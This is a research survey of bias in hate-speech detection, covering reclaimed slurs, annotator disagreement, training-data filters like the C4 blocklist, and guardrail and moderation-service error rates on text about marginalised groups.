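Other recent work trains a classifier to rely on the words that human annotators marked as the reason for their label. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), this raised BNSP AUC from 0.76 to 0.84, so the classifier missed fewer attacks on groups, but it did slightly worse on the measure of false positives. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) found that RoBERTa with fairness-aware training was more accurate than plain BERT or RoBERTa, which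 suggests that such training needn't reduce accuracy.

Many developers now skip training and ask a large language model whether a text is hateful. They can't use most of these methods, but they can change the prompt. Wang and colleagues added an instruction about fairness to the prompt for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The disparity in false positives between Christians, Muslims and Jews fell from 21.1 to 4.7, and accuracy on those comments rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. But the disparity between men and women in missed abuse grew from 3.7 to 5.2.

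Dedicated classifiers still wrongly flag text about gay people as hate speech. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested them on text written by language models. Among the samples about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 correctly and 508 wrongly. All but one of the other detectors also produced many false positives on these samples.

Prompted language models seem to make a different mistake. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, put seven group names into the same 421 HateCheck templates and had four recent models classify the resulting sentences. On harmless templates, the differences between groups largely disappeared. Earlier signs of such differences came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. This is encouraging, but only 96 of the templates were harmless, and all were short. HateCheck has also been public since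 2021, so the models may have been trained on it.

On hateful templates, two of the models missed attacks on women more often than the same attacks on other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Tencent's Hy4 Preview, for example, did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful. Wang and Song compared its explanations for 30 templates. In 22 of them, the explanation described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as not aimed at a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. The gap remained after they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt.

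## Reclaimed slurs: tests, community labels and disputed answers

The same sentence with a reclaimed slur can be affectionate from a friend and abusive from a stranger, so a classifier given only the text often lacks the information to tell them apart. This problem is smaller for some words than for others. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. Pride reclamation turns a slur into an acceptable, dignified name for the group, as has largely happened with "queer". Insular reclamation, as with the n-word, expresses camaraderie among members, but the word remains an unacceptable way to refer to the group. After pride reclamation, a word is close to an ordinary identity term, so adding harmless training examples should help a classifier with "queer" much as it did with "gay", but it helps much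 less with insular uses.

### Sentences with agreed answers

HateCheck, the public suite of short test cases, includes 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "I'm the freshest n-word in the room". In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial services and two BERT classifiers that they had trained on different sets of tweets. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cases that each model labelled correctly.

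| Test | Cases | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements with a group name | 126 | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Positive statements with a group name | 189 | 22% | 53% | 54% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 81 | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Slurs used as abuse | 144 | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |

Perspective did fairly well on neutral statements like "I live with two Muslims" but wrongly flagged almost three quarters of the reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja had perfect scores on group names, but it flagged very little overall and caught only 9% of the hateful cases. It still flagged 81% of the reclaimed slurs, a larger share than it flagged of slurs used abusively.

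Results for individual words suggest that the models reacted mostly to the slur itself. SiftNinja got all 15 cases with the b-word right and all 66 others wrong. Perspective got all 51 cases with the n-word or a form of the f-word wrong, but it got 11 of the 15 with the b-word right and, judging by its total, 12 of the 15 with "queer". The BERT classifier with the smaller training set got 17 of the 19 n-word cases right, despite failing on most neutral group names. A likely reason is that its training tweets had a separate label for "offensive" text, which the researchers counted as not hateful.

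These are the easy cases, because Röttger and colleagues wanted every sentence to have one clear answer. They removed any sentence on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. A reader of the "freshest" sentence naturally assumes that the speaker is Black. The models failed even where the wording made the speaker's identity fairly obvious.

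*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested two toxicity classifiers on 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 queer slang terms, collected from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. The false positive rate was 7.81% for the classifier that comes with Dolma, a large dataset for training language models, and 31.16% for a version of HateBERT. Reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some examples with drag slang, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", scored as high. Much of this slang comes from African-American and Latine communities, so a site that used these classifiers could wrongly flag their speech even if it exempted every reclaimed slur.

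One researcher labelled most of the examples, and 33 volunteers checked about 12% of the collection. The volunteers largely agreed with that researcher on whether a sentence was harmful (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was only 0.22 on whether the author belonged to the group the sentence mentioned. If people can't reliably tell this from a sentence, a classifier that sees only the sentence probably can't either.

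### Telling a model who wrote the text

If a classifier fails because it doesn't know the speaker's identity, one remedy is to supply it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test set called QueerReclaimLex to test this. From tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they picked ones that used a slur without apparent contempt but that Detoxify rated highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight different words, including "queer" and the f-word.

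Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the sentences, two for each. They labelled each sentence twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author was an outsider. They found 15.5% of the sentences harmful if the author was a member and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider.

Some of this large difference comes from the instructions, which required annotators to count a pejorative slur or a negative stereotype as harmful if an outsider wrote it. Only causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system counted as harmful regardless of the author. The researchers also dropped 88 cases in which one annotator answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful". Still, the annotators had to decide whether each use was pejorative, and they usually accepted an outsider's use only when it quoted, recalled or discussed the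 slur.

Dorn and colleagues then asked three language models to judge the same sentences. One prompt contained only a definition of harm and the post. Another also stated whether the author was a member of the group, and a third added four worked examples with explanations. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but its other figures give an estimate for posts by members, assuming 15.5% of the 752 posts in this test were harmful.

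| Model | Harmful posts caught, post only | Harmless posts flagged, post only | Harmful posts caught, author and examples | Harmless posts flagged, author and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | about 81% | 90% | about 37% |
| LLaMA 2 | 90% | about 70% | 78% | about 21% |
| Mistral | 65% | about 38% | 28% | about 11% |

Context helped a lot, but with it Mistral missed most of the harmful posts. Worked examples seem to have mattered more than stating that the writer was a group member. When the prompt included only that statement, LLaMA 2 still flagged about 77% of the harmless posts.

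Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on 464 posts whose wording clearly showed that a group member had written them, as "us" does in "some of us are actually really dumb". No model's F1 score on these posts exceeded 0.24. But comparing F1 scores is misleading here, because F1 tends to be low when few posts are harmful, and the published figures suggest that only 15 of the 464 were. A model that caught 90% of those 15 and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest would still have an F1 of about 0.37. Estimated as in the table, GPT-3.5 flagged around 59% of the harmless posts in this subset and LLaMA 2 around 45%, lower rates than on the full set. So the models probably responded to signs of membership, though much too weakly.

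All three language models are now several generations old. A current model would probably make better use of a sentence about the author, but moderation systems rarely have that information. The test also starts from tweets that Detoxify had already rated toxic, so the error rates don't apply to queer people's posts in general.

### Disagreement within the group

QueerReclaimLex, like many recent datasets, relies on members of the targeted group to decide what is harmful. Chance and colleagues tested whether members agree with each other. They gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate-speech datasets, and selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They recruited annotators through three networks for researchers, Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML. The annotators completed 21 tasks: six on the n-word, six on one of the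 other slurs and nine on the third.

Each annotator answered the same questions about every post, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted, and which kind of reclamation was present, if any. Annotators also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider.

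The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators actually disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two annotators each mark half of the posts as hate speech. If they answered at random, they would disagree on about 50% of the posts. If they disagree on 10%, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8, which researchers usually consider high. If they disagree on 42%, alpha is only 0.16.

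| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Agreement was low for every question. Annotators all agreed on the kind of reclamation for only 3–7% of the posts, and their answer was almost always "neither". No post had unanimous agreement on either pride or insular reclamation.

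The −0.06 for the n-word may have a different explanation. Alpha can be near zero even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. Suppose two annotators both say "report" for 90 of 100 posts and disagree about the other ten, each saying "report" for five of them. They agree 90% of the time, but chance would produce about as much agreement, so alpha is about −0.05. Most of the study's annotators probably wanted outsiders' uses of the n-word reported. Perspective gave the n-word posts comparatively high scores, and the annotators' answers for outsiders were close to those scores.

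For each post, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity attack score with the share of annotators who would report the post. If a post scored 0.75 and two of six annotators would report it, for example, the gap is 0.42. The table gives the average gap.

| Assumed author | f-word | n-word | b-word | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the group | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Outsider | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

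Overall, Perspective matched the annotators better when they assumed the author was an outsider. Almost all of this difference comes from the n-word. For the f-word the two gaps are nearly equal, and for the b-word Perspective was closer to the annotators when they assumed the author was a group member. The comparison treats Perspective's score as the probability that people would object, an interpretation that Hartmann and colleagues reject. But Perspective gives each post the same score whoever wrote it, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the annotators' answers.

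Some of the widest gaps were for sentences that Perspective scored far above the annotators' judgment, such as "Smoking 20 f-words at once is insanity", which uses the British word for cigarettes, and "I'm a big black b-word and I love it!"

Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement of this kind is a real feature of reclaimed language and should not be treated as annotator error, and their seven interviews support this. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and considered it the language of cisgender gay men. The study counted this person as a member of the LGBTQIA+ community, but they felt like an outsider to the word. An interviewee who discussed the n-word said the ending matters because "-er" more strongly signals malice.

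The numbers can't show how much of the disagreement is of this kind. The researchers gave no training, some annotators were not native English speakers, and many found it hard to imagine a reclaimed reading of a post that seemed plainly hostile. Annotators left 12% of required answers about the b-word blank, partly because some posts were about actual dogs. In QueerReclaimLex, where annotators had a detailed definition of harm, pairs gave the same answer for 83% of the sentences when the author was a member. Chance and colleagues' study shows that shared membership doesn't guarantee agreement. But its 21 annotation tasks all came from networks of AI researchers, so the figures don't describe Black people, women or LGBTQIA+ people in general, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they do.

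### Guessing who the author is

MultiPRIDE, a public competition in early 2026, tested how well current methods recognise reclaimed slurs and whether information about a post's author helps. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset of 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English with terms related to LGBTQ+ people. For each post, five annotators judged whether the term was used in a reclaimed way, and the majority answer became the label. In all, 165 native speakers took part, some of them LGBTQ+ and some not.

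Nineteen teams entered. The organisers ranked them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts. They also trained a BERT-like baseline model for each language.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Alpha | Baseline, text only | Best score, text only | Best score with author's biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
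| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.738 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.576 | 0.642 | no biographies |

A system that labelled every English post "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48, so the winning 0.642 is a weak result. The winning system was built on Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, with a list of reclaimed terms. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) gives more detailed results for a system that scored 0.620. That system found about a third of the reclaimed English posts and was wrong about seven in ten of the posts it labelled "reclaimed". Most of its score came from the much more common non-reclaimed posts.

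The Italian scores look far better, but individual words often predicted the label. In the test data, 451 posts with "trans" were labelled as not reclaimed and only five as reclaimed, while variant spellings of an Italian slur for gay men appeared only in reclaimed posts. A system could do well by learning these patterns without understanding anything about the speaker. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza reported in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* that a simple classifier using only words and short strings of letters performed strongly. The organisers had also searched for posts with words like "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses, and they warn that models may rely on such cues.

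Scores were highest in the language where annotators agreed most and lowest where they agreed least. Disputed labels may limit how well any system can score, because a majority vote treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous answer. But Italian also had the most reclaimed training examples, and three languages aren't enough to separate the two causes.

For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the short biography from the author's profile, which may state that the author is gay. But more than half of the systems did worse with biographies than without them, and the largest improvement was about 0.03. Teams with big drops blamed generic text such as "Music lover", which gave the model no useful information and diluted the signal from the post.

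Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer each author's identity more directly. They used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label authors as affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community or not, based on their posts and biographies. It labelled about 40% as affiliated. They then combined a network trained to predict these labels with another trained to detect reclaimed slurs. On their development data, the combined system scored 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a plain baseline. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so inferring identity brought no measurable gain.

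This method could do serious harm. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping, and they used the labels only to train their system. A platform that applied the method to its users would have to estimate their sexuality from what they write, including users in countries that punish homosexuality. A leak or a government demand for the data could then expose people who had never come out. The errors would also follow stereotypes, because the system would be less likely to treat a gay man's use of a slur as reclaimed if his profile mentioned only football. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation because the practice supports surveillance.

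### Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans slurs except when people use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and make their intent clear. The Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, has repeatedly found that Meta fails to apply this exception.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. In November 2021 it posted pictures of Arabic words that people use against effeminate men. The caption explained that the author did not condone the words, had suffered abuse with one of them, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post in turn:

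1. The first, responding to a report of nudity or sexual activity, left it up.
2. The second, responding to a report of sexual solicitation, removed it as hate speech.
3. The third restored it after the user appealed.
4. The fourth removed it again after another user reported it as hate speech.
5. The fifth rejected a second appeal.

Meta restored the post permanently only after an employee happened to notice the case and asked for an internal review. The Board called the removal a clear error. It couldn't establish why three moderators had made the same mistake, because Meta didn't ask them to record their reasons. The moderators' detailed guidance was available only in English.

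The case shows that human review doesn't always solve the problem, even when the author has stated the intent plainly. It also shows that whether a word is treated as a slur can depend on the region. Meta keeps separate slur lists for different markets, and after the Board took up the case, the company removed one of the words from its general Arabic list but kept it on the Maghreb list.

Similar errors have continued. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a set of images from Brazil about older lesbian couples. Meta removed an image that contained no slur, apparently because two others contained a reclaimed slur. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) covered five more wrongful removals. One was a podcast clip in which a Greek drag queen described herself with a local equivalent of the f-word. Another was a video about a 19th-century Dalit revolutionary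 whose name includes a word that others have used as a caste slur. Meta reversed all five decisions once the Board asked about them.

The Board chooses its cases, so they can't show how often Meta makes this mistake. That would require knowing, for each language, the share of permitted posts with slurs that Meta removes. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish accuracy audits that would allow comparisons between languages, but Meta had not shared the data by June 2026. Only one of the five posts in the June decision was in English, but HateCheck, QueerReclaimLex and SLAyiNG cover only English.

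### Choosing a rule

A site could allow slurs by default and remove them only when something else in the text is abusive, but whether this is sensible depends on who uses the site. According to the QueerReclaimLex labels, about 22% of such sentences would be harmful if members of the targeted group wrote nine in ten of them, and about 76% if members wrote only one in ten. If members wrote about half, allowing every sentence would cause roughly as many errors as removing every sentence. Real posts by outsiders would probably be harmful more often than these figures suggest, because the labeled sentences all began as friendly or neutral tweets by queer people. Allowing slurs by default is reasonable on a queer forum and risky in the comments of a general news site. It also makes more sense for "queer" than for the n-word.

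Asking for context is less drastic. A site can invite the author to explain a flagged post before it decides, and Meta now lets users add context when they appeal. The site doesn't have to guess anyone's identity, and people can choose how much to reveal. But this puts the work on people the classifier has wrongly flagged, and an abuser can falsely claim to belong to the group. It helps only if someone reads the explanation and knows how to apply it, and three of the five moderators in the Arabic case evidently did not.

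Letting communities set their own rules works best when the community is an actual place, such as a forum with its own moderators, who may know the people involved. It is harder when "community" means everyone who is Black or gay, because someone has to decide who speaks for them. The trans interviewee and a gay man who uses the f-slur with friends would write different rules. Hostile users can also turn systems that count reports or votes against the group. The owner of the Arabic account told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-reported its posts. Individual settings avoid the need for a common rule, but a switch that hides the n-word would hide friendly uses along with racist ones.

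Researchers could also publish every annotator's answer instead of a single label for each post, and train a model to predict the split, such as "four of six members would report this". Tests could then include disputed posts. HateCheck and QueerReclaimLex removed cases on which annotators disagreed, and SLAyiNG keeps 121 uncertain ones out of its public version, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence of how a model handles disputed posts. Predicting a split reliably would take many more annotators than these studies had. If three of six people would report a post, the true share in the wider group could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

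A site that receives a predicted split can match its action to the degree of agreement. It could remove posts that nearly all members would report even if another member wrote them, leave up posts that few would report from anyone, and send the rest to a moderator who can see the conversation. The disputed posts would still be hard to judge, but software would not remove them automatically.

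## Filters on training text and guardrails on chatbots

Identity-term bias can reach a chatbot at two points. Developers often run a pretraining filter, either a word list or a toxicity classifier, to remove abusive and sexual pages from the web text used to train the underlying language model. Once the chatbot is in use, a guardrail labels the messages it receives and the replies it writes as safe or unsafe. A commenter whose post disappears from a website may notice and appeal, but nobody is told when a filter drops a web page from a training set. Researchers therefore have to look for the errors in the data or in the models trained on it.

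### The C4 word list

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers assembled for training language models. To keep out offensive text, they dropped every page that contained any word from a public blocklist. The list's compilers had meant it to stop a search engine from suggesting rude completions. It includes "porn" and "sex" as well as the f-word and the n-word.

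In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had excluded and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

To see which groups lost most, they searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each mention and removal:

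$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{mention})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive if the filter removes pages that mention a group at a higher rate than pages in general, and zero if the rates are equal. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had higher PMI than terms for race and ethnicity.

Many of these removals were correct. The team read a random sample of 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of the wrongly excluded pages were about same-sex relationships. The presence of "sex" on the list may explain this, because an article about same-sex marriage will almost always contain the word. A word list can therefore remove text about a group without containing the group's name. Adding harmless examples helped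 Jigsaw's classifier but can't help here, because one listed word is always enough to exclude a page.

The word list also excluded 42% of the pages that an automatic tool classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. African American English made up only 0.07% of C4 after filtering, but most of that scarcity has other causes, since reversing the removal rates puts its share before the word list was applied at about 0.11%. The tool learned its dialect categories from tweets, so it may misclassify longer web pages.

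### Loss of quality after detoxification

Developers can also try to make a language model less toxic after training it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first continues the training on harmless comments only. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it generates text. The third, GeDi, combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generates ten versions and returns the least toxic. All four rely on the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, where comments about gay people are toxic more often than average.

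The team measured the damage with perplexity, which is low if a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on those with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

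Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. Before detoxification, perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times as high as on the same tweets in White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest settings, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of real tweets also found that quality fell more after prompts in African American English, especially in how well the continuations stayed on topic.

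The comparison for group names is less controlled than the one for dialect because the tweets weren't counterfactual pairs. Tweets that mention Muslims may be harder to predict for reasons other than the name. But the researchers also used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the test. This would also have removed any harmless tweets about gay people that Perspective wrongly flagged, so the test may have missed some of the worst cases.

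### Training on text that Perspective approved

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used Perspective to filter pretraining text. They trained one language model on C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, and three others on subsets of C4 that excluded every page above a chosen Perspective score. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the pages.

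The strictest filter made the model less toxic according to both Perspective and human raters, but it also changed which outputs Perspective still flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the standard model's outputs and in 4.1% of those flagged with a score above 0.5. With the strictest filter, the share of flagged outputs containing "gay" rose to 30.2%. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

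The share of flagged outputs containing "gay" can rise even if the filtered model doesn't write more offensive text about gay people. Suppose the standard model produces 1,000 flagged outputs, of which 41 contain "gay". If filtering removes 864 of the others and leaves those 41, they make up 30% of the remaining 136. Welbl and colleagues report shares, not counts, so the number of flagged outputs containing "gay" could also have increased.

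One of the researchers read 50 of the outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Excluding the unclear ones, about half were false positives, though Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rough estimate from one reader. Group names weren't the only cause of false positives. After strong filtering, Perspective also gave scores of 0.90 or more to a description of a Belgian-style ale and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

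As a language model becomes less toxic, false positives make up a larger share of what a biased classifier flags. A developer who kept pushing the toxicity score down at that stage could succeed mainly by teaching the model not to write about gay people and Muslims.

The strict filter also made the model worse overall. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest for the standard model to predict. A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have shown how much of these effects came from having less text, much as the control model did for Dixon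 and colleagues.

Small differences in loss are weak evidence that a model treats groups alike. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that reject a model's drafts while it is in use. Suppose a filter accepts every ordinary draft but lets one about a female actor through only with a small probability ε. The filtered model still gives any such text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, it follows that

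$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If ε is one in a hundred million and the text has 100 tokens, the increase is at most 18.4/100, or 0.18. That is about the same as the increase from the strictest training filter on the least toxic pages of C4 (0.17), yet this model would almost never write about female actors.

Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so its output generally shouldn't include reclaimed slurs, even where members of the group can use them safely. That is a reasonable rule for what a chatbot writes but a poor reason to remove the words from training text, because a model trained on few friendly uses of a slur will probably misread a user who writes it.

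### Three guardrails on web text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining filters and guardrails on the same text. They took sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran four filters on them: the C4 word list, a list of slurs from Hatebase, the toxicity classifier that comes with Dolma, and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrails of about the same size: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. To identify whom a sentence mentioned, they searched for gender and nationality words and looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

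| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 18.6% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 18.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 23.8% |
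| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than sentences about cisgender people and men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems erase marginalised groups twice, before training and again in use. Their figures for non-binary people support this conclusion less well. Llama-Guard and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than sentences about men, although the paper's text describes an increase.

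These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, not all sentences about a group. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 "unsafe", or 1.5% to 4.2%. Llama-Guard would therefore probably flag far fewer than 38.1% of ordinary sentences about transgender people.

This selection also makes the groups hard to compare. More than three quarters of the transgender sentences contained a word from the C4 list, compared with about half of the cisgender ones. Most words on the list are sexual, so a guardrail that reacts to sexual vocabulary would flag more of the transgender sentences even if it ignored the word "transgender".

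The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose Qwen3Guard flags 70% of the sentences with a listed word and 20% of those without one, whoever they mention. These rates fit its reported agreement with the word list (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), if that figure describes the flagged sentences. It would then flag

$$0.485 \times 70\% + 0.515 \times 20\% \approx 44\%$$

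of the cisgender sentences and, by the same sum with 0.768 and 0.232, 58% of the transgender ones. The difference of 14 points is more than half of the actual 25. The same method explains nearly all of the gap for MD-Judge but less than half of it for Llama-Guard. If the agreement figures cover the unflagged sentences as well, vocabulary explains less.

For women, the estimate accounts for about 7 of Qwen3Guard's 14 points, and sexual advertising is a likely reason. The paper's examples include promotions for webcam performers and for "call girls in Hyderabad", which all three guardrails flagged. Such advertisements mention women far more often than men. However, listed words are only a rough sign of sexual content. The filters missed these examples, and the word "sex" also appears in plain statements about transgender people, such as "her sex assigned at birth".

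To separate the effect of a group's name from that of the topic, researchers would need counterfactual pairs, with "transgender" and "cisgender" in otherwise identical sentences. The study supports the weaker conclusion that guardrails label a good deal of web text about transgender people and women as unsafe, apparently in part because of sexual vocabulary.

### The Central American result

The figures were most extreme for sentences that mentioned people from Central America. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of these, against 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and MD-Judge 65.9%. The name of a nationality seems unlikely to cause this on its own, especially as Llama-Guard flagged only 30.3% of the sentences about North Americans and 31.7% of those about people from the Caribbean.

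The filter results suggest a different explanation. The C4 word list matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, while the Hatebase list matched 0.2% and HateBERT flagged 0.4%, so nearly every sentence contained a sexual word and hardly any contained a listed slur. Ordinary writing about a whole region wouldn't be so uniform. The sentences may have come from a few websites with repetitive sexual text, or the Wikidata search may have linked a name common on such sites to a person born in Central America.

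The sample must have included at least about 400 sentences to produce a rate of 0.2%. But 400 sentences from one website are much weaker evidence than the same number from different websites. Stranisci and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole documents when they measured agreement between systems, but their confidence intervals for the flag rates treat every sentence as independent. They don't report how many websites or which words produced the Central American result, so neither explanation is proven.

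Sexual vocabulary seems to matter for the other regions too. The C4 list matched 82.2% of the sentences about East Asians, and Qwen3Guard flagged 82.7%. For people from Western Asia, the figures were 34.6% and 38.7%. The correlation between the two rates is 0.93 across all ten regions analyzed. The differences between regions may reflect which nationalities appear in sexual text on the web more than the effect of their names on guardrails.

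### Would people keep the flagged text?

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. Several features of the design make these figures poor estimates of the false positive rate.

The team deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so clear cases, which people would more often agree to remove, were rare. The students were also judging what to keep in a training set, whereas guardrails are meant to control what a chatbot writes. Someone might reasonably keep an advertisement for cannabis sweets in a training set, so that a model learns such things exist, and still not want a chatbot to write one. The students were also reluctant to remove anything. They agreed on 85% of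 the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each wanted to remove only about one sentence in six (if both removed equally often).

They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information, including one about how doctors examine warts, and 54 because they expressed political viewpoints. They disagreed about sex work, marking some advertisements for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, and others for keeping because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

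Calmer text triggers far fewer refusals and flags. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and also ran the passages through OpenAI's moderation service. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5's rate was lower than the older GPT-4.1's on almost every topic. As with Perspective, the results changed without announcement. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more passages about Israel.

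### Commercial moderation services

Many companies rent a moderation service instead of running their own model. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. One was Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. The table shows results on Civil Comments and on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset in which most of the hateful statements avoid slurs.

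| Service | Harmless flagged, Civil Comments | Abuse missed, Civil Comments | Harmless flagged, ToxiGen | Abuse missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

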